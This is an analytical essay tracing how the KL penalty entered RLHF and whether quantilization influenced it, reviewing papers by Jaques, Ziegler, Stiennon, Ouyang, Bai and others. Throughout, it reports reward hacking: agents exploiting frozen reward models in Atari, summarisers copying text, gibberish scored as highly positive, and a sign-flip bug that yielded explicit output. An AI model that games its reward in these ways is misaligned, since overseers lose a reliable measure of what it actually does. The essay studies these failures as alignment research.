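Their simplest experiment separates the parts of the penalty better than the melody study does. The network received a reward of 1 for generating a valid molecule without sulphur, 0 for an invalid string and −1 for a molecule with sulphur.

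| Training | Without sulphur | Average molecular weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66% | 371 |
| Score only | 98% | 585 |
| Score and log ρ | 92% | 232 |
| Anchored network | 98% | 367 |

When trained on the score alone, the network wrote long strings of C. Adding log ρ to the score stopped that but led to small, simple molecules, since the best policy is then to repeat the single string with the highest total. An entropy bonus should have helped, but Olivecrona and colleagues found that it led to invalid strings. The anchored network avoided sulphur and otherwise stayed close to the original. The exact formula for the optimum predicts its success rate fairly well. At σ = 2, the formula multiplies the odds of a sulphur-free molecule by e⁴, or about 55, which would raise the share of such molecules from 66 per cent to about 99.

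Unlike a quantilizer, the anchor does not cap the density ratio. In another experiment, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to the drug celecoxib, after removing it and its close relatives from the training data. The original network gave celecoxib a log-probability of −19.2, or a probability of about one in 200 million. With σ = 15, celecoxib made up about a third of the trained network's output, so its probability had risen by a factor of roughly 70 million. That was the aim here, but the formula would do the same for a molecule whose score was too high.

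### Dialogue from a fixed batch

*Way Off-Policy* (Jaques et al., 2019) applied the penalty to conversations with people. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on this batch, without any new conversations, so that they could test the bots before release.

Learning from a fixed batch makes the winner's curse in Q-learning much worse, because the agent can't correct its estimates by trying the actions it has overvalued, as an exploring agent would. Its errors are also largest where it has the least data. The chatbots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. If that many equally good words had estimates with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the word with the highest estimate would seem about 4 units better than it was.

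The penalty counters this by keeping the bot near language to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, which the batch is also likely to cover. Jaques and colleagues compared the penalty with two other remedies. One runs the value network several times with random parts switched off and uses the lowest estimate. The other, a version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), draws candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

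The reward came mostly from signs that users were enjoying themselves: positive sentiment, laughter, and longer messages and conversations. The bots also earned reward for staying on topic and asking questions. Ninety people chatted with the bots and gave 718 ratings. The total below is the sum of the scores for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, each on a seven-point scale.

| Method | Fluency | Total |
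|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning, lowest estimate | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL control, Q-learning | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ-learning | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL control, Ψ-learning, averaged reference | 3.47 | 14.44 |

The reference policy in the last row averages several of the chatbots. As a group, the chatbots with KL control did significantly better than the others, though none came near the maximum of 35.

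Without the penalty, the Q-learning bot asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the full 30 tokens. The bots with KL control became cheerful and polite instead. With the penalty, the reward for questions did no obvious harm. A bot trained with KL control on this reward alone had a total score of 14.71 and the highest fluency score of any bot.

BCQ is the closest of these methods to quantilization, since it amounts to best-of-n for each word, and it came last. This result is only weak evidence against quantilization, because the values BCQ used for selection were unreliable and the researchers had left out a component of the original method that they thought might be critical. BCQ also selects each word separately, so with n candidates per word it can make a 30-word reply up to n³⁰ times more likely. It therefore provides much weaker protection than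 a quantilizer that ranks whole replies.

The unpenalised bots suffered from both overestimated values and a flawed reward, so the ratings can't show how much the penalty helped with each problem. RLHF usually trains on fresh output from the current policy, so the flawed reward matters more there. According to a footnote, the new bots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but got no better ratings for quality. Carey's quantilizers similarly beat agents that maximised a flawed reward but did not consistently beat imitation.

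### Distrust of the reward

In both papers, Jaques and colleagues justify the penalty partly by the unreliability of rewards. *Sequence Tutor* warns about handwritten rewards. In the dialogue paper they go further, arguing that nobody knows the true reward for conversation, so maximising a substitute may make conversations worse. Their reasoning is close to Taylor's for quantilization, but it came from watching generators repeat the letter N or ask endless questions, whereas Taylor reasoned about hypothetical agents much more capable than people.

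The two proposals also treat the reference differently. A quantilizer's designer has to trust the base distribution, but Jaques and colleagues trusted neither the reward nor the data. Their melody network repeated notes most of the time, and they suggested that a similar method could reduce biases that language models learn from text. They used the penalty to keep the output realistic and varied while the reward corrected particular faults, not to bound an unknown harm.

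Neither paper cites Taylor's work or anything else on quantilization. The researchers may still have known of it, but they didn't need it for the method, which they trace in detail to control theory. In the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues do cite a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and others on reinforcement learning from human preferences. They cite it as an example of asking people for explicit feedback, an approach they thought would not scale.

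## How did the penalty enter RLHF, and what reasons were given?

The KL penalty entered RLHF in September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on human preferences. They took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues and expected it to keep the model's output varied, coherent and within the range where the reward model is valid. In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT gave only one reason for the penalty, which was to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Earlier researchers who learned rewards from human preferences had already seen agents exploit their reward models, and dealt with this by collecting new judgments during training.

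### Fresh feedback instead of a penalty

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the usual scores. A reward model learned from people's choices between two clips, each one to two seconds long. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, collected in under an hour.

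These agents started from random behaviour, so they had no earlier policy worth staying near. A penalty for leaving the starting policy would have been roughly equivalent to an entropy bonus, which Christiano and colleagues did use, to keep the agents exploring while the reward predictions changed. They trained the robots with TRPO, whose trust region limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it drifts in total. Their other precautions were against overfitting in the reward model. They averaged the predictions of several networks, penalised large weights and assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

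An agent could still exploit a reward model that had stopped learning. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the reward model learned just part of the true reward. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training.

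Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained the agent to imitate an expert player. This gave them a sensible starting policy, but they didn't penalise divergence from it. They used a supervised loss that pushes the agent to value the expert's action above the alternatives by a set margin. This loss applies only to the recorded demonstrations, so it is closer to the mixed losses of translation and summarisation research than to a KL penalty. The policy trained only by imitation played most of the games badly, so there was little reason to stay close to it.

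Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. A finished reward model should make learning easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. With continuing feedback, people could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found persistent exploitation only when feedback had stopped.

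### The penalty in GPT-2

Eight people wrote the 2019 paper, including Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2018 one. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which already wrote fairly fluent English, so the starting policy was now worth preserving.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the model two style tasks and two summarisation tasks, one on news articles and one on Reddit posts. In the style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens, and labellers picked the most positive of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The reference policy for the style tasks was GPT-2 after further training on books. For all four tasks, the researchers also sharpened the reference policy by making likely tokens even more likely, so the penalty measured drift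 from the sharpened policy.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" follows two papers by Jaques and colleagues, one on melodies and molecules and one on dialogue, in using a "KL constraint" to prevent excessive drift. The paper gives three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model's score. In the style tasks, it also serves "to encourage coherence and topicality", because people were asked to judge only style.

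Coherence was therefore part of the task, and the researchers used the penalty to specify it. They told labellers in the sentiment task to choose the most positive and happy continuation and did not mention grammar or sense, so even a perfect model of these judgments could have rewarded cheerful text that made no sense. *Sequence Tutor* had split its objective between reward and penalty in much the same way. For summaries, the labelling criteria included accuracy and whether the text made sense on its own, so the reward already covered coherence.

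To keep the reward model valid as the policy moved away from the reference, Ziegler and colleagues also used the Atari work's remedy of collecting comparisons during training and retraining the reward model, which they did 19 times. They also tried having the policy and the reward model share a network, partly in the hope that this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. This failed because the reward model overfitted, having at most 60,000 examples to the policy's two million. So they were concerned about exploited reward models from the beginning, as well as about incoherent text.

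### What the GPT-2 experiments tested

To study the method under controlled conditions, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. An appendix gives two continuations of each of three passages. Without a penalty, all six are the same text, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly". The theory predicts this collapse onto a single response when a policy maximises reward alone.

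When an entropy bonus replaces the penalty, the six continuations differ but are still gibberish, and all of them contain the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The bonus was set to target an entropy of 30 nats, equivalent to about ten trillion equally likely continuations. Both models had an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive.

The samples are good evidence that the penalty's entropy term prevents collapse and that its likelihood term is needed for readable text. They are weaker evidence about the range in which the reward model is valid, because Ziegler and colleagues treated the classifier's score as the true reward in this experiment, and the gibberish scored very well on it. That reward was incomplete, so the text could become nonsense without any error in a learned approximation to it.

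They also plotted reward against KL divergence for a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They knew the reward function, so they could compare their policies with the exact optimum. They estimated the optimum's reward by drawing many continuations from ρ and weighting each by exp(r/β). After the usual two million training samples, the policies earned noticeably less than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Reward kept rising at larger divergences, where estimating the optimum by sampling took too much computation.

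According to the caption, the extra reward makes the text less natural, but the graph doesn't measure naturalness. It only shows the reward achieved at a given divergence, so it can't show where a further increase in reward stops being an improvement.

The main style experiments used 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untuned model's 88 per cent of the time for sentiment and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. In the sentiment task, they also preferred them to those of the model trained on the review classifier 77 per cent of the time. The researchers aimed for divergences from the untuned model of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, so a policy could improve a great deal, by the labellers' standard, without moving very far from it. But these comparisons did not include a model trained on human preferences without the penalty, and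 the labellers again judged only style.

Continuing to collect comparisons during training made no clear difference in the style tasks, but for summaries, labellers preferred the model trained this way about two thirds of the time. Both versions had a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty alone did not keep the policy where the reward model was reliable. However, Ziegler and colleagues caution that training runs varied considerably.

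The summarisers also learned to copy. Those trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 per cent from news articles. Labellers preferred their output to human-written summaries 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A KL penalty could do little about this because the fault was in the human judgments, and copying was not especially unlikely under the reference policy, since the untuned model already copied some of the time.

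### Summaries and the frozen reward model

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They cite only the dialogue paper by Jaques and colleagues for the penalty, and they give two reasons for using it. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging exploration and deterring collapse to a single mode. It also keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen".

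They no longer mention coherence as a purpose. They don't explain why, but possible reasons are that labellers now judged the whole summary and that the reference policy was a model trained on human-written summaries. Another result suggests that likelihood had become a poor guide to quality. When labellers compared two summaries from models trained on human feedback, the supervised models' log-probabilities matched their choices at most half the time, while the new reward models matched them 62 per cent of the time.

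The researchers had also given up continuous feedback. Ziegler and colleagues had found that it complicated the software and made experiments hard to debug, and that they often discovered bad labels only after training on them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. The reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained, the condition under which Ibarz and colleagues had found persistent exploitation. Neither OpenAI team draws this connection, but the change left the penalty to limit exploitation of the reward model, as fresh feedback had done in the games.

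To test how far they could optimise, Stiennon and colleagues then trained policies against an earlier reward model with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, quality fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

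One of the policies had a divergence of about 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token, since the summaries were at most 48 tokens long. The GPT-2 experiments had offered no such direct evidence that a learned reward becomes misleading as the policy moves away. The main models, trained with a moderate penalty, did well. Labellers preferred the smaller one's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time.

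### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Ouyang and colleagues give one purpose for the penalty in InstructGPT, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". They cite nothing for the penalty itself, although they say that their reinforcement learning step follows Stiennon and colleagues. The formula had not changed and still contained an entropy bonus. They explain the penalty in only one sentence, in a description of methods, so the omission of entropy doesn't show that they had stopped caring about variety.

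They also tested whether the penalty could preserve the model's existing abilities. RLHF had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Increasing β greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on these two tests. Measuring the divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results.

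Adding updates that increase the likelihood of pretraining text worked better, with little loss of reward. This brought back the mixed loss from translation and summarisation, now alongside the KL penalty and for a different purpose. The pretraining updates probably worked better because the penalty covers only what the policy writes in response to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. A policy can stay fairly close to its reference on those prompts and still get worse at other tasks.

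Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe similar work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which also studies overoptimisation directly. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's particular errors. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can't detect errors that both models share, and they may share many because they learned from the same pool of labellers.

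Bai and colleagues used the KL divergence from the initial policy to measure how far a policy had moved. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the exact KL optimum follows the same square-root relationship and reaches Mroueh's upper limit on the gain.

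Bai and colleagues trusted the reward model's scores "at least on-distribution with the training set", much the same condition that Ziegler and colleagues had called the range where r is valid. One of their examples shows that a reward model can fail on fluent text. Anthropic researchers wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one that admitted ignorance and one that gave a detailed explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the inaccurate answer much higher, possibly because they had been trained only on text written by models. A reward model can therefore be as wrong about a coherent answer as the review classifier was about gibberish, and a penalty that only kept the text readable would not prevent this. To keep the text being scored close to the reward model's training data, Bai and colleagues updated the model with new comparisons about once a week,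 a slower version of the remedy from 2017.

### Later explanations

Later accounts kept the concern about readable text but made it part of the explanation of overoptimisation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human feedback with feedback from AI systems, justifies the penalty as a way to avoid high-scoring language that is unnatural or of low quality, and calls this problem reward hacking. For the penalty it cites Fox and colleagues, who had wanted to correct noisy value estimates, and a 2019 paper by Geist and others. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, credits Jaques and colleagues' dialogue paper and also describes nonsensical text as a result of overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives only one reason for the penalty, the risk that the policy will exploit errors in the reward model.

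*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system for reasoning models that omits the penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning may diverge a great deal from its starting point. The system also replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer. *DAPO* treats these as separate decisions, but the second supports the first, because the one reason that Ouyang and colleagues gave for the penalty no longer applies without a learned reward model.

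## Did quantilization influence the decision to adopt the penalty?

Quantilization probably didn't influence the decision, or did so at most slightly. Paul Christiano, one of the eight researchers who brought the KL penalty into RLHF, compared it to quantilization in an online discussion around the time their paper appeared. But the paper credits the penalty to earlier work on melodies, molecules and dialogue, and that work shows no sign of having drawn on quantilization.

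The clearest evidence of influence would be a citation, or a statement by one of the researchers that quantilization led them to the penalty. Without either, a design feature that only quantilization explains could also suggest influence, as could a reason to think the researchers would have left the penalty out without knowing of quantilization. Quantilization could have influenced them only if they knew of it, but showing that they did would prove little by itself.

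### Citations and design choices

The GPT-2 paper by Ziegler and colleagues has 48 references, and none is by Taylor or about quantilization. The closest is a 2018 paper on reward modelling co-written by Tom Everitt, who had led the work on quantilizing agents and corrupt rewards a year earlier. Ziegler and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as one of several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, not as a source for the penalty.

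A missing citation is weak evidence, though, because the reference list also leaves out work closely related to the penalty. It has nothing by Todorov or Kappen, who developed KL control, and it omits a 2017 OpenAI paper by Schulman, Chen and Abbeel that has the same penalised objective. Ziegler and colleagues cited only their nearest precedent for the penalty, so they could easily have left out an idea that had merely encouraged them to use it.

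Later papers offer less evidence about the original decision because the penalty was by then an established part of OpenAI's method. Stiennon and colleagues cite only the dialogue paper for the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues cite nothing.

The design doesn't point to quantilization either. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the reference policy, which would be pointless for a quantilizer because it uses only the ranking of actions. A quantilizer's designer would also want a base distribution that is safe to sample from. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened their reference policy to improve the quality of its text and, for the style tasks, trained it further on books, the source of the prompts. Their instructions for the sentiment task told labellers not to choose sexually explicit or offensive continuations,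 which suggests that they expected the reference policy to write some.

In some experiments they adjusted β automatically to reach a chosen divergence. They explain that training runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Without that practical reason, the adjustment might look like an attempt to decide in advance how much optimisation to allow.

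One stated purpose of the penalty, keeping the policy where the reward model is valid, is close to Taylor's concern, but Ziegler and colleagues assumed that a reward model is most accurate on text like its training data. Taylor made no assumption about where the score is accurate, and assumed instead that the base distribution does little harm on average. Several of the eight researchers had also worked on the Atari experiments in which agents exploited frozen reward models, so they had reason to worry about such exploitation without reading Taylor.

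### The search for a trainable quantilizer

Taylor described quantilizers in an online post in September 2015, and the replies include an exchange about how anyone could build one. The critic was apparently Christiano, because the other participant mentions "your post on mimicry", and Christiano had written about mimicry for a blog about controlling AI.

The critic argued that nobody had an efficient way to sample from the top slice of the base distribution in general, and that it was unclear how to train a network to do so. A quantilizer is the best policy when an adversary may choose any cost function, but developers can't compute that worst case, so they can't train against it, even if some setting of the network's parameters would make it a good quantilizer.

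The critic proposed considering only cost functions that a second network could learn. Developers could then train both networks in parallel by gradient descent. The second network would look for costs that the agent incurs much more often than the base distribution does, and the first would change the agent's behaviour to avoid them. The critic thought this looked much more like existing practice, especially apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations.

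The reply was that for moderate values of q, an agent could draw many samples and evaluate them. For small values of q, an adversary could bet, at some fixed odds, that an action came from the AI system rather than the base distribution. The critic had been thinking of cases where drawing about 1/q samples would be too slow, so the system would have to search for good actions. The critic agreed that something like this betting game was needed.

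With suitable odds, the game enforces exactly the cap that defines a quantilizer. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an action a comes from the agent's policy π or from the base distribution ρ. The adversary sees the action and may bet that it came from the agent, winning 1 if this is right and losing 1/q if it is wrong. A plan to bet whenever a comes up earns, on average,

½ [π(a) − ρ(a)/q].

The adversary profits from betting on an action a only if π(a) exceeds ρ(a)/q, so it has no profitable bet exactly when the agent obeys the cap. If q is 0.01 and an action has a base probability of 0.001, the adversary profits once the agent takes that action more than 10 per cent of the time. Using a learned adversary makes the method trainable, but it catches only the violations it can recognise.

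The same game leads to the KL penalty if the adversary estimates probabilities instead of betting. The best estimate of the odds that an action a came from the agent is the density ratio π(a)/ρ(a), and the average of its logarithm over the agent's actions is the KL divergence. With a language model, developers don't need an adversary because they can calculate π(a) and ρ(a) directly.

The KL penalty therefore has much of what the critic wanted in 2015. It fits into an ordinary training objective, gradient methods can optimise it, and it doesn't require 1/q samples for each answer. But the exchange shows only that the critic, probably Christiano, understood quantilization and wanted a practical version of it. Neither participant mentioned KL divergence, and the solution they discussed was to use an adversary. Taylor published the connection to KL divergence the following April.

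### Christiano's essays on mimicry

Christiano's essays explain why anyone would want something between imitation and maximisation. *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" system that predicts what its user would do and does the same. Christiano calls this approach more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* identifies the main problem as the difficulty of imitation, since learning to imitate someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

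The second essay describes a video game in which a human expert sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. A classifier telling the two apart may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. If developers train the AI player to pass as human, it may then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by ignoring them. The same difficulty arises in Taylor's Sudoku example, where an AI system can solve the puzzle but not in the way a person does.

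In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes to solve the problem by having the human adapt too. A person always performs the task, but tries to make the result look like the AI system's work. The AI system tries to imitate the person, and a classifier tries to tell them apart. In the video game example, the expert would stop collecting stars.

The classifier has to be good enough to distinguish success from failure, so that the AI system can pass as the person only by succeeding. The AI system optimises only for fooling the classifier, not for results in the world, and the person makes all the decisions about how to achieve the goal. This is meant to make a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But the method can only teach the AI system to do things that it and the person can do in the same way, so an AI system that can only crawl can't learn to move at all from a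 person who can only walk.

This is quite different from the KL penalty, under which the model pursues a score, the reference policy stays fixed and nobody adapts to the model. The essay on meeting halfway ends by anticipating better schemes "that capture the best aspects of mimicry and maximization". jessicata proposed Rényi penalties with the same aim, because both imitation and maximisation have flaws.

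Neither of the two essays that describe the classifier game mentions quantilizers or KL divergence. They show that Christiano and Taylor were working on the same problem with overlapping approaches, so a KL penalty would have looked familiar to Christiano for several reasons. That makes it harder to credit quantilization in particular.

### The newsletter comment of 2019

The most direct evidence of a connection comes from a discussion about iterated amplification, a method that Christiano proposed for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, and copies of the current model answer them. Together, the person and the copies form an "amplified" agent, more capable than the model alone but slower. Developers then train a new model to match the amplified agent, either by imitating its answers or by reinforcement learning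 with the amplified agent as the judge. They then repeat the process with the new model.

The discussion took place in the comments on issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of research. A reader asked what would happen under reinforcement learning if the judge had a security hole. With enough computation, training would eventually produce an answer that exploits the hole, then reward that answer and make it more common. The reader suspected that earlier experiments had avoided this only because researchers had used limited computation, which amounts to unintentional mild optimization.

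The reply suggests two safeguards, meeting halfway and "something like quantilizing". In the second, the policy has to stay near the original one, and the reply notes in parentheses that "we impose a KL constraint" to limit drift from "an attempted-imitation".

Christiano wrote the comment. It discusses the purpose of *Against mimicry* in the first person, and another participant quotes the comment's opening sentence as Paul's. The date is less certain. *Adversarial Examples*, an index of forum posts on that subject, dates the newsletter to 22 August 2019, so Christiano wrote the comment on that day or later. He may have written it shortly before or after the GPT-2 paper, which came out in September.

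Christiano's "we" probably refers to the GPT-2 team. He uses "you" for the suggestions and switches to "we" only for the KL constraint, as if describing something a real group does. The GPT-2 paper also calls its penalty a KL constraint and uses it to limit drift. Christiano was the paper's contact author.

The comment is good evidence that Christiano saw the penalty at the time as similar to quantilization and as a possible defence against an exploitable judge. But we can't tell from it how the team chose the penalty. If the paper was due within weeks when he wrote it, the team had already settled on its method and collected most of its human comparisons. Christiano could have started with quantilization and looked for a practical substitute, or noticed the resemblance after adopting the penalty for other reasons. The other seven researchers may never have thought about quantilization.

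The phrase "something like" is also vague. In a related exchange, another researcher compared quantilizers to a rule that a model must always satisfy its overseer, rather than just lose reward when it doesn't. That rule has no base distribution, so people in these discussions were using the term loosely. Someone in the exchange had also suggested quantilizers as a solution, so Christiano may have chosen the word because readers would recognise it.

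Christiano also did not have great hopes for either safeguard, calling both "tricky but maybe helpful". His larger concern was that developers would have to fix the security holes anyway, for two reasons. First, searching through many actions for the highest-rated one is a good algorithm, and a system has to be able to use it to remain competitive. Second, iterated amplification strengthens whatever optimisation people themselves do, and that optimisation can exploit the same holes even if reinforcement learning does not.

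The reader disagreed with the first reason, arguing that an overseer who conducts a search can adapt it to the situation, for example by testing fewer candidates or avoiding those likely to trigger a flaw, while designers who constrain reinforcement learning have to choose one constraint in advance for every situation. This objection also applies to the KL penalty, since β is normally the same for every prompt, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Christiano answered the reader that the main hope was security amplification, a separate proposal for making the overseer harder to fool. Since he expected so little protection from staying near the original policy, he is unlikely to have adopted the penalty mainly for that purpose.

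### Whether the penalty needed quantilization

RLHF researchers would very probably have adopted the penalty even without quantilization. Jaques and colleagues had published it in 2016, and Olivecrona and colleagues had used a closely related penalty for drug design in 2017. Both groups did so because their generators exploited the reward or lost what they had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues needed a way to keep the text coherent when labellers judged only its style, and such a method already existed for sequence models.

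Researchers on game-playing systems adopted similar penalties for other reasons. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its developers first trained it to imitate human players, then penalised KL divergence from the imitation during reinforcement learning. They did this because an agent that explores without such guidance rarely discovers the long strategies that people use. Researchers at Meta later used KL penalties in agents for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. An agent trained only against copies of itself can develop habits that human allies don't understand, and the penalty keeps it closer to human play.

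The rules of both games determine who wins, so neither team needed the penalty to protect against a flawed measure of success. Some of these researchers may have known about quantilization, but they had sufficient reason to use the penalty without it. When a system starts from a good imitation of people, its developers have reason to preserve that imitation, and a KL penalty is an easy way to do so.

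Quantilization could still have had a weaker influence, by making Christiano more receptive to the penalty or more inclined to see it as a safety measure. The comment is compatible with both, but neither would have changed whether the GPT-2 model had a KL penalty.

### The claim that it was an accident

A later forum comment argues that AI developers ended up using quantilization entirely by accident. It describes the KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization, because it starts from a reasonably safe distribution and optimises it only to a limited degree. According to the comment, developers use the penalty because the model's text becomes incoherent without it, and usually not out of concern for alignment. The comment adds that because the safety benefit is accidental, developers might give it up, or may already have done so.

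The first premise is only partly right. The KL penalty and quantilization belong to the same mathematical family, but a KL limit does not cap the density ratio, so a developer who adopted the penalty by accident did not also get Taylor's guarantee.

The premise that the reference distribution is reasonably safe is doubtful for the model that started RLHF. While changing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued the lowest ratings while staying close to natural language. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered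 the problem only when training had finished.

The penalty had kept the text fluent, but the text was still the worst the model could produce by the labellers' standards. GPT-2 could already write such text, so the policy did not have to move far from it. The team usually limited the KL divergence to 10 nats for the sentiment task, which is enough for a policy to write nothing but a kind of text that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 could do the same. Neither method offers much protection when the reference policy produces harmful text more often than that.

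The premise about mush has better support, since the GPT-2 model did produce gibberish without the penalty. But Ziegler and colleagues also wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and the InstructGPT paper mentions only overoptimisation. Both concerns are about a model scoring well without doing what people want, a central problem in alignment.

The GPT-2 paper also presents its work as a contribution to AI safety. Ziegler and colleagues argue that methods such as amplification and debate will need models that communicate with people, and they describe training on human preferences as a step towards those methods. They used one penalty for both fluency and safety, so it is misleading to contrast a practical reason for the penalty with a concern for alignment, at least in its first use in RLHF.

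The formula can fairly be said to resemble quantilization "by accident." Control theorists had developed it before Taylor proposed quantilization, and Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence models without citing Taylor. But at least one person at OpenAI understood the resemblance, since Christiano pointed it out in 2019. Many later developers may have copied the penalty without knowing about quantilization, so "by accident" describes their use of it better than OpenAI's.

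The prediction that developers might drop the penalty has partly come true, though not for the reason the comment gives. DAPO omits it to let a reasoning model move far from its starting point. Knowing about quantilization might not have changed the developers' decision, since a quantilizer would also limit how far the model could move.

The comment also describes how training in several stages can remove the protection less visibly, if the reference policy is reset to the latest model at the start of each stage. The changes from each stage then add up, as successive steps do with trust regions, while the text can remain sensible throughout. Even a strict cap on the density ratio would not prevent this, because the caps multiply from stage to stage.

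## Did quantilization influence how the penalty is tuned?

Quantilization had no visible influence on how developers tune the KL penalty. In Taylor's theory, the right amount of optimisation depends on how much hidden harm the designer can accept. Developers have chosen β for practical reasons, such as making training runs comparable or stopping before measured quality falls. Since 2025 many have dropped the penalty or repeatedly updated its reference policy, and a designer guided by quantilization would have reason to avoid both.

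### Choosing q from a tolerable cost

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A designer who can estimate the base distribution's cost should therefore set

q = (expected cost of the base distribution) / (highest acceptable expected cost).

If human traders cause $1 million of hidden damage on average and the designer can accept $20 million, the designer sets q to 0.05. With a smaller q, the damage could exceed that limit in the worst case, and a larger q would give up utility unnecessarily.

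The same reasoning gives a value for β. If no reward exceeds r_max and the reference policy's average reward is r̄, the exact optimum makes no response more than exp((r_max − r̄)/β) times likelier. To keep that factor at or below M, a developer needs

β ≥ (r_max − r̄) / log M.

If the top reward is 5 above the average and M = 100, β must be at least 1.09. At β = 0.1, the factor could be as large as e⁵⁰.

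Jeremy Gillen rejects the usual rule for q in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post written about eight years after Taylor's paper. Gillen argues that designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He would instead measure how well the agent's estimate of human values performs on examples outside its training data, and derive q from that.

Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions. Its loss on a plan is the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the plan's true value. Held-out examples provide a limit B on the average loss under the base distribution. Let m be a constant that makes the loss plus m non-negative, so that Taylor's proof applies to it as a hidden cost. The agent's average loss on the plans it chooses is then at most

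(B + m)/q − m.

If B is 0.2 and m is 1, this limit is 1.4 at q = 0.5 and 11 at q = 0.1. The harder the agent selects, the more the true values may differ from its estimate. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all utility functions within the limit. Nobody sets q by hand, and a more accurate estimate allows more optimisation.

The result is often a quantilizer, but in some of Gillen's simulations the best policy also leaves out the very highest-scoring plans, because the estimates for those plans are too noisy. Taylor had already derived q from a simpler limit on average error. Gillen discovered this only days before posting.

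The method needs a tight limit on the error, and theoretical limits can be loose. Gillen cites a limit of about 16 per cent for a classifier of handwritten digits whose actual error was about 1.8 per cent. A reader predicted that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation. Gillen agreed, but hoped they would be slightly less tempted to tamper with a derived q than with an arbitrary one. Another reader pointed out that almost any regularisation, including the KL penalty, is optimal against some worst case, so designers still have to decide which worst case to guard against.

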